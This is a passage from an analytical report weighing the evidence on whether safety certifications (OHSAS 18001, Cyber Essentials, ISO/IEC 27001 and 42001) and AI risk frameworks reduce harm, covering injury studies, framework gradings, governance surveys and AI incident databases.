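Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. A new plant manager who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and repair the machine guards, and the repairs would then look like an effect of the certificate. Random assignment would solve this problem. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes such a trial in the US, in which Johnson and Toffel took part. Certification is harder to test this way because companies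 choose it and have to do much of the work themselves.

The injury data are also incomplete. Michaels told a US House committee that, by the Bureau's own estimate, its survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. If certified and uncertified sites miss the same share, the 20% figure still holds. The true effect is larger if certification makes a site record injuries more carefully, and smaller if managers hide injuries to protect a certificate.

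The certification industry had an interest in the result. Its trade body contributed the certification data, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022). LRQA, BSI and Bureau Veritas, which all sell certification, publicised the findings, and Bureau Veritas overstated them by writing that the study "eliminates all doubt". However, the injury figures came from a government survey that the industry did not control.

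### Danish workplaces that were already safer

The strongest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones from 2010 to 2018. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and the difference was almost unchanged, at 15%, three years after. The gap in all reportable accidents did not widen either.

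This is hard to reconcile with a 20% effect on severe accidents. If certification had reduced them by a further 20%, the risk after three years would have been about 31% lower than at the matched workplaces (0.86 × 0.80 = 0.69), which is outside the 95% confidence interval of 3% to 25% lower. The starting figure is also uncertain, so the study doesn't rule out a small effect.

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for certification. In the second case, the standard did reduce accidents, but a comparison that starts at certification would miss that reduction. The same problem could make the US estimate too low.

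In an earlier survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) found that certified ones reported doing more about health and safety, in both procedures and practical measures. Together, the two studies suggest that a company can make more effort, which an auditor can see, without having fewer severe accidents. The accident study appears to come from a project described by the University of Southern Denmark, which links Danish certificates to accidents and was funded by the country's Working Environment Research Fund.

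### The Spanish and Iranian studies

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms and had funding from the Basque government. Managers reported in interviews whether their firm was certified and how many accidents it had had in the previous two years. The average rates were:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | 1,898 certified firms | 3,249 uncertified firms |
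|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

After adjusting for industry and size, the researchers found slightly fewer minor accidents in certified firms and no significant difference in serious ones. They call the link loose, partly because their model explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents. But chance largely determines whether a particular firm has an accident in two years, so a model could explain very little of the variation even if certification prevented a fifth of accidents.

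The high fatal rate may depend on very few deaths, because the averages give every firm equal weight. One death in a firm of ten people counts as a rate of 100 per 1,000, so eleven such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce almost the whole figure.

It is also doubtful that all 1,898 firms were certified. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, put the number of certificates worldwide at 56,251 in 2009, around the time of the survey. If all 1,898 firms were certified, the sample contained over 3% of the world's certificates, even though it included fewer than one in 200 Spanish firms. The survey's researchers checked some answers against other data where they could, but some managers may have been thinking of a different safety audit. Wrongly labelled firms would make the two groups look more alike and hide part of any effect.

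*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared injuries at three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in Iran from 1999 to 2009. It found no overall effect from certification. One certified company improved greatly, but its injuries had already fallen from 20 per 100 employees in 1999 to 9 in 2002, the year it was certified. The researchers also suspect that companies left some injuries out of their records, perhaps deliberately and especially after certification.

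### Selection, matching and sample size

In the US research, safer sites were more likely to seek certification. In the Spanish research, certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, and the correlation across 51 industries was about 0.6 for both minor and serious accidents. These findings are compatible, because a dangerous industry may have more certificates while the safer firms within it are the ones that apply. In Spanish construction, certified firms reported 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 for uncertified firms. But the certified firms were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

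A study that ignores industry can even reverse the result. Suppose uncertified firms have 100 accidents per 1,000 employees in construction and 20 in retail, and a certificate prevents a fifth of them in both. If three-quarters of certified firms are in construction, but only a quarter of uncertified ones are, the averages are:

certified: ¾ × 80 + ¼ × 16 = 64

uncertified: ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 20 = 40

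The certified firms look 60% worse, even though certification made each of them safer. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues adjusted for broad industry groups, which removes some of this distortion. They had no figures from before certification, so they could not check whether the firms already differed.

The Iranian study had such figures but covered too few companies. One of its certified companies averaged about seven injuries a year, with yearly totals ranging from 1 to 15. A 20% reduction would have meant one or two fewer injuries a year, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The study could have detected a very large effect but not one as small as the US result, so it should not be counted as evidence against that result.

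Other studies also disagree. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues list a study of four Colombian companies that found no fall in accidents, and studies of 149 Spanish firms and 37 Croatian firms that found a fall. *COR Evaluation Report* found mixed results for COR, a Canadian certification scheme. Between 2001 and 2015, certified firms had 14% fewer lost-time injuries but only 3% fewer disabling injuries. Certified firms may have given more injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home, which would lower the lost-time count without preventing any injuries.

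Another of the studies they list found that injuries fell slightly at Californian companies after they adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality rather than safety. Orderly procedures may prevent accidents whatever their purpose, or companies that seek certificates may be improving anyway in ways that matching doesn't account for. The second explanation would cast some doubt on the US study of OHSAS 18001 as well.

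Certification probably prevents some injuries at some workplaces. The US estimate of 20% is the best available for injuries in general, but the Danish study is a good reason not to expect the same effect for severe accidents or in every country.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Information security is a closer comparison for the refund assistant because both involve attackers. Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it specifies what an organisation has to install or configure.

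The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which helps run Cyber Essentials, commissioned a consultancy to evaluate the scheme. The resulting *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Other official figures are 60% for small and medium-sized firms, in the National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022*, and 92%, in Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024). If these two figures are comparable, certified organisations went from making 40% as many claims as the others to making 8% as many. Five basic controls are unlikely to have become so much more effective in two years, so a change in the groups compared or small numbers of claims may partly explain the difference.

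The 92% figure comes from the provider of the insurance that eligible organisations get free with their certificate. This policy covers only £25,000, and some organisations told the evaluators that they already had better cover elsewhere. After an attack, they might claim on that other policy and appear in these figures as having made no claim. Selection bias is also likely, since The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in early 2024. Those that volunteer may be unusually careful, though the most common main reason for first getting certified was to meet a requirement of government contracts.

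The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not count attacks because, DSIT explains, they may be too infrequent to measure and organisations may not disclose them. Most holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them, but uncertified organisations were similarly confident about their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection. Among holders who used the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

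The evidence for the controls themselves is better. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet, compared with none without them. The study tested known weaknesses and did not measure losses from real attacks, but it at least shows how the certificate could reduce harm.

Incidents can also lead to certification. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organisations were more likely to improve their use of the five controls after an incident that caused them tangible harm. ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, from a company that sells compliance software, adds that they were more likely to gain an ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials certificate. A count of past incidents would therefore make certified organisations look careless. Comparing the years before and after certification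 would make it seem more effective than it is, because an unusually bad year is normally followed by a better one anyway.

### ISO/IEC 27001, profit and share price

Researchers have studied the financial effects of ISO/IEC 27001 more than its effect on breaches. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) summarises several of the financial studies. Two of them, covering 32 and 25 companies, found no significant benefit to share prices. A third, *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm*, found a positive market reaction to 111 announcements. Another linked certification at 143 US-listed firms to higher profitability and productivity.

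None of these results shows that fewer customers had their data stolen. Investors may expect a certificate to prevent breaches, or just to win contracts. A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, but a sample containing only breaches can't show how often either group is breached. For example, if 10 of the 40 organisations had been certified, that would be reassuring if half of all similar organisations held certificates, but worrying if only a tenth did.

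Differences in the scope of certificates add to the difficulty. A certificate can cover a single office or a whole corporation, so a breach at a certified company may have happened in a part that no auditor examined. The US injury study avoided this problem by comparing individual sites.

The financial results of workplace safety certification are mixed too. Lo and colleagues studied 211 US-listed manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved after certification, with larger gains where operations were more complex. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 44 US fashion and textile companies in which sales rose but return on assets fell. Sales could rise without an improvement in safety, because large buyers such as Apple and Cisco have asked their suppliers to get certified.

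The same distinction applies to enterprise risk management, which manages all of a company's risks together. It aims to protect the company's objectives, so profit and share price are natural measures of its success, but they are poor measures of harm to other people. For example, ending the leaks of customers' details in T3 would save the retailer only $25 a year, too little for any study of profits to detect.

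### How far the results apply to AI

Some of the refund assistant's harms resemble workplace injuries more than others. Paying an honest customer twice (H2) is fairly similar, since it happens by accident, probably often, and leaves a record. For such errors, the US study gives some reason to expect that naming an owner, looking for causes and checking the results would help.

Rare harms are much harder to study. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction, at the usual 5% significance level. If events are independent and the companies are otherwise alike, a standard approximation gives:

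company-years needed in each group = 353 ÷ events per company per year

Ten companies followed for two years provide 20 company-years. With the retailer's estimates, the formula gives:

| Event | Expected number a year | Company-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Refund triggered by text in an email, in ordinary use (T1) | 20 | 18 |
| Stranger obtains a customer's details (T3) | 0.5 | About 700 |
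| Mass fraud campaign (T1) | 0.05 | About 7,000 |

The real numbers would be higher, because companies differ and fraudulent emails tend to come in waves. The assistants would also need to stay much the same, but a supplier may replace its model several times during the study.

Many AI harms also go uncounted. Suppose the retailer wrongly refuses 40 valid claims a month and notices 4 of them. After seeking certification, it starts rechecking refusals, reduces the wrongful ones to 32 a month and notices 16 of them. Its recorded errors quadruple even though wrongful refusals fall by a fifth. Workplace injuries are also undercounted, to a lesser degree, even though US employers must report them when surveyed.

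Preventing deliberate harm in one place can move it elsewhere, which makes a safeguard look more effective than it is. If two similar shops each suffer 20 frauds a year and one improves its checks, four of its frauds may move to the other. A study comparing the shops would then find 16 frauds against 24 and report a one-third reduction, although the total is still 40. Workplace accidents don't move between factories in this way. The Cyber Essentials evidence is therefore more relevant to T1 and T2 than the injury studies, but it is also weaker.

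The evidence also supports technical controls more than management systems. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and self-reported, but the result is a reason to ask a certified AI supplier which controls it has tested.

The retailer can get better evidence by rechecking a sample of refusals for six months before it adopts a standard, and continuing in the same way afterwards. It will then know whether its error rate fell. To judge whether the standard caused the fall, it would also need figures from similar retailers that had not adopted it.

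## Whether risk frameworks have reduced harm from AI

The best test of an AI risk framework would compare harm at organisations that use it with harm at similar organisations that don't. No known published study does this, or compares organisations using several layers with those using only one. Such studies may exist, but the evidence people usually cite is weaker.

### Four kinds of evidence

This table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest, with examples for the refund assistant:

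| Evidence | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Graded documents | A reviewer gives the retailer's AI policy 70 out of 100 | What the retailer promises to do |
| Reported practices | A manager answers in a survey that clerks recheck refusals | What the manager believes, or wants others to believe |
| Counted incidents | A public database lists two failures of the assistant | Which failures became known |
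| Compared outcomes | Wrongful refusals fall further at retailers that adopt a framework than at similar ones that don't | Whether the framework probably reduced harm |

A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. The retailer could have an excellent policy that nobody follows, or recheck refusals every week and still not pay the customers it wronged.

Nearly all the available evidence belongs in the first three rows, partly because the field is young. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications that use language models, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

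### Grading the developers' safety frameworks

SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve frontier developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 criteria based on the four components that Campos and colleagues proposed, and gave each component equal weight. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

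Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI got 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%.

| Component | Median | Highest company score | Score from combining the best commitments of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
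| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The last column suggests that a typical developer could triple its score by copying commitments that its competitors have already made.

The ranking is less reliable. The criteria come from a framework that SaferAI researchers helped to write, so a low score partly reflects how much a company's framework differs from their own proposal. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, considered evidence beyond the companies' frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores also date quickly. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

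Even a perfect score would not show that a company's models do less harm. Stelling and colleagues check whether a commitment is present, not whether it would work, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also can't check whether companies keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results. A company with careful staff but a brief public document would score too low.

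The law could also change the scores without changing what companies do. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore make the framework's promises vaguer, which would lower the company's score even if its engineers worked the same way as before.

Stelling and colleagues write that raising a framework's score from the median to 54% could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. Their study doesn't test that assumption. Anthropic scored highest and still had the testing incidents of 2026, though a few incidents at one company can't show whether better frameworks reduce risk. The audit of the NIST framework by Madhavan and colleagues also assessed a text, so it doesn't test the assumption either.

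### What studies of ISO/IEC 42001 measured

BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 and certifies companies against it, interviewed 16 people at organisations that had adopted the standard early. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard*, lists customers' trust, a benchmark for good practice, a checklist for finding gaps, more efficient operations and easier compliance with regulation as the five benefits they saw, but does not list fewer incidents.

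Most of the organisations thought they would probably seek certification as the standard matured, so many presumably had no certificate yet. BSI also asked whether the standard would help them use AI responsibly, according to AI Standards Hub's *Lessons from businesses on enabling responsible use of AI systems*. Answering required a prediction, and people who have just chosen a standard are likely to make a favourable one. Still, the interviews suggest that the standard could reduce harm by helping organisations find AI systems whose risks they would otherwise not manage. Many interviewees found it hard to identify every use of AI in their organisation and felt that the standard helped.

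*Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System* (Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 44 people who work in logistics in Brazil. They rated the relevance of 15 possible benefits of the standard from 0 to 10, and customer satisfaction and operational efficiency were among the highest rated. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn and email, whether or not their companies had adopted the standard, and about 64% were in a single state. The paper was submitted in October 2024, ten months after the standard came out, so few respondents can have had much experience of it.

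Mazzinghy and colleagues conclude that adopting the standard promotes efficient processes and lower costs, but the survey shows only that people in the industry consider such benefits important.

Later papers can make this evidence sound even stronger. Muhammad and colleagues cite the Brazilian survey and a hospital study by Ranjbar and colleagues as reporting "operational benefits following ISO 42001 implementation". But the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management, Patient Safety* describes the hospital study as a gap analysis. It compared healthcare organisations against the standard and found that they weren't ready to use AI on a large scale, because of old systems, fragmented data and immature management. A gap analysis measures how far an organisation is from meeting a standard, so it can't show the effects of meeting it. Claims that ISO/IEC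 42001 has proven benefits are therefore worth checking against the studies they cite.

Companies have also described their own projects. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) explains how the supply-chain company TVS SCS UK matched the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing management systems, including those for information security, quality, and health and safety. The account is useful for planning because it shows how much earlier work a company can reuse. Showing an effect on harm would require figures from before and after the project.

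### Surveys of governance and incidents

Larger surveys ask organisations about both their AI governance and their incidents. Two of the best known give very different pictures:

| | McKinsey | EY |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 500 organisations, none in China | 975 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion |
| Date | December 2025 to January 2026 | Summer 2025 |
| Subject of the question | AI incidents | Financial losses from "AI-related risks" |
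| Share reporting any | 8% | 99% |

The results come from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and a press release by EY (2025). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on the McKinsey survey and notes that the survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. The most common risks in EY's survey were failure to comply with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company could experience these without anyone being injured or losing property.

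The companies EY surveyed are also large, which gives them more chances for something to go wrong. The gap between 8% and 99% still matters, because people can cite a survey to argue either that AI incidents are rare or that nearly every company has them.

McKinsey's average score for the maturity of organisations' practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, on a scale from 1 to 4, while the share of organisations with incidents stayed at about 8%. Stanford HAI reports that, among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures could mean that better governance achieved nothing, or that it kept incidents from rising faster as AI use grew. Comparing incident rates at mature and immature organisations would help, but McKinsey's article doesn't include that comparison. The samples of organisations with incidents are also small, since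 8% of 500 is only about 40.

McKinsey reports that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI have an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. But the score partly measures governance, so naming an owner probably raises it directly.

Among these surveys, a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies comes closest to linking governance with harm. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the AI Index as finding that the share of organisations reporting fewer incidents was eight percentage points higher than in 2024. The answers are respondents' own impressions, so an organisation that had few or no incidents after introducing a policy may credit the policy, although most organisations in the survey had no incidents anyway.

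EY surveyed 975 executives and found that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. These figures measure business performance rather than harm, and richer or better-run companies may be more likely to buy monitoring. In a separate article, EY writes that companies with monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks". Only about ten of the executives surveyed reported no losses, so the survey can't show that monitoring prevents losses altogether. At best, it could show that companies with monitoring had fewer or smaller losses.

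Executives' reports about controls may also be unreliable. EY asked its respondents to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. If so few can recognise a suitable control, their answers about which controls their companies have are weak evidence. A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), for example, reports that 90% of respondents believe employees use AI, but this figure records respondents' beliefs rather than observed use.

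McKinsey and EY both sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit if readers conclude that governance is worthwhile. Their figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check exactly what each firm asked before relying on the answers.

### The analysis of 480 incidents

Researchers can start from recorded failures instead of relying on companies' answers. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They used automated searches of the news reports and database records to look for signs that organisations had taken the post-deployment steps set out in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law).

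They found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires in 77.1% of the incidents. In only 24 cases had the organisation's own monitoring detected the problem. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456. The difference in coded compliance with Article 72 was striking:

| How the incident came to light | Incidents | Coded as compliant or partly compliant |
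|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Someone outside | 456 | 5.3% |

Mumtaz and colleagues regard this as their most consequential finding, and recommend monitoring to organisations that can start with only one measure. Monitoring may well be a good choice, but the comparison is poor evidence for it because the two variables overlap. The researchers coded compliance with Article 72 from words about monitoring in the reports and from how the incident was detected, so an incident that an organisation found through its own monitoring already met part of the criteria for compliance. Their statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't correct for this overlap.

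Suppose the refund assistant leaves 50 valid claims unpaid. If a clerk finds the unpaid claims in a weekly check, the incident counts as internally detected and the check counts as evidence of monitoring. If a newspaper finds them the day before the check, the incident will probably be coded as non-compliant, although the retailer has the same procedure and the customers have lost the same amount.

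Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. Organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, so monitoring itself may not explain the difference. Incidents may also never reach a public database when a well-run organisation finds and fixes the fault quietly. The 24 cases are therefore unusual in that the organisation found the problem itself and the public still heard about it.

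The 77.1% figure means only that public reports contained no sign of monitoring. Companies may still have monitored their systems, since a journalist writing about a harmful chatbot has little reason to describe the company's logs. The researchers also applied Article 72 to all 480 incidents, although it covers only high-risk systems. The figure is not a rate of lawbreaking either, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force when these incidents occurred.

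A high score for compliance with the NIST framework can be misleading, because a company could earn one by withdrawing a product that had failed badly. Almost half of the incidents (48.8%) showed high alignment with the framework, largely because organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases. They typically did so after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

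The researchers could reach no conclusion under the GDPR in 92.2% of the 219 incidents it applied to. They also report that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but the requirement to do one is not among the nine provisions they list as coded.

The study's most basic limit is that its sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many failures monitoring prevented. The student thesis on data breaches has the same limit.

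The sample also provides very little evidence about threat modelling. The researchers removed deliberate misuse and misinformation, which roughly halved the number of cases, and later removed scams and impersonation. Most of the refund assistant's six threats fall into these categories, so the sample would exclude such incidents. Better data on misuse would be hard to find. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

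The study still gives organisations a reason to listen to outsiders. The 95% share of incidents that outsiders revealed is probably too high, because the database relies on public reports. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even a retailer with good monitoring should therefore make it easy for customers to report an unpaid refund.

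### Why incident counts are a poor measure

Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025. In the same period, incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 to 362. If frameworks reduced harm, one might expect incidents to fall as more companies adopted them.

This doesn't show that the policies failed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things:

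recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

The count rose by 55%, but what this means for safety depends on the other two quantities. The changes in use and recording here are invented:

| Change in use | Change in the share recorded | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55% higher |
| Doubled | None | 22% lower |
| Doubled | Up by half | 48% lower |
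| Doubled | Down by half | 55% higher |

Nobody has reliable figures for either quantity across all AI systems. The same rise in incidents could therefore mean that AI has become much safer to use or much more dangerous.

The share of AI incidents that is recorded depends partly on how they are collected. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically in several languages, and it recorded more incidents in January 2026 (435) than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Both mostly record sudden, dramatic events and tend to miss small, widespread harms.

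Databases also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a fault in the supplier's model causes wrongful refusals at 30 shops, a database might list one incident, 30, or one for each customer affected.

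Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many cases each entry covered, the total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the 2025 entries described individual cases or safety tests, but three described harm to many people at once, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The apparent increase may therefore be due more to OpenAI publishing a number than to any change in its chatbot.

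Compulsory reporting would help, but the existing requirements are narrow. In the EU, they cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. None of these laws requires the reports to be public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. The refund assistant falls outside all of these rules, so the retailer could wrongly refuse claims for years without any of the errors appearing in official incident counts.

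As long as most reporting is voluntary, a count of reported failures can also make an honest company look worse. A company that looks harder for failures, as the retailer does when it rechecks refusals, will have more to report. If customers or investors judged companies by the count, every company would have a reason to stop looking.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest replacing the general count with a precise question about who is exposed to what, how often a certain harm occurs, and over what period. Analysts then estimate exposure and harm separately, and decline to classify the trend if the data are too poor. This is difficult to do across all AI systems, but a single company knows how much it uses its own system. The retailer could ask, "Each month, how many of the valid refund claims that customers email to the assistant are still unpaid after a week?"

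Interpreting the answer would require both the rate and the total. If valid claims rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a month and the number left unpaid rises from 18 to 24, the rate falls from 0.45% to 0.40%, although a difference that small could be chance. The total no longer meets the retailer's limit of fewer than 20 people a month, so the owner has to act even if the assistant is making fewer mistakes per claim.
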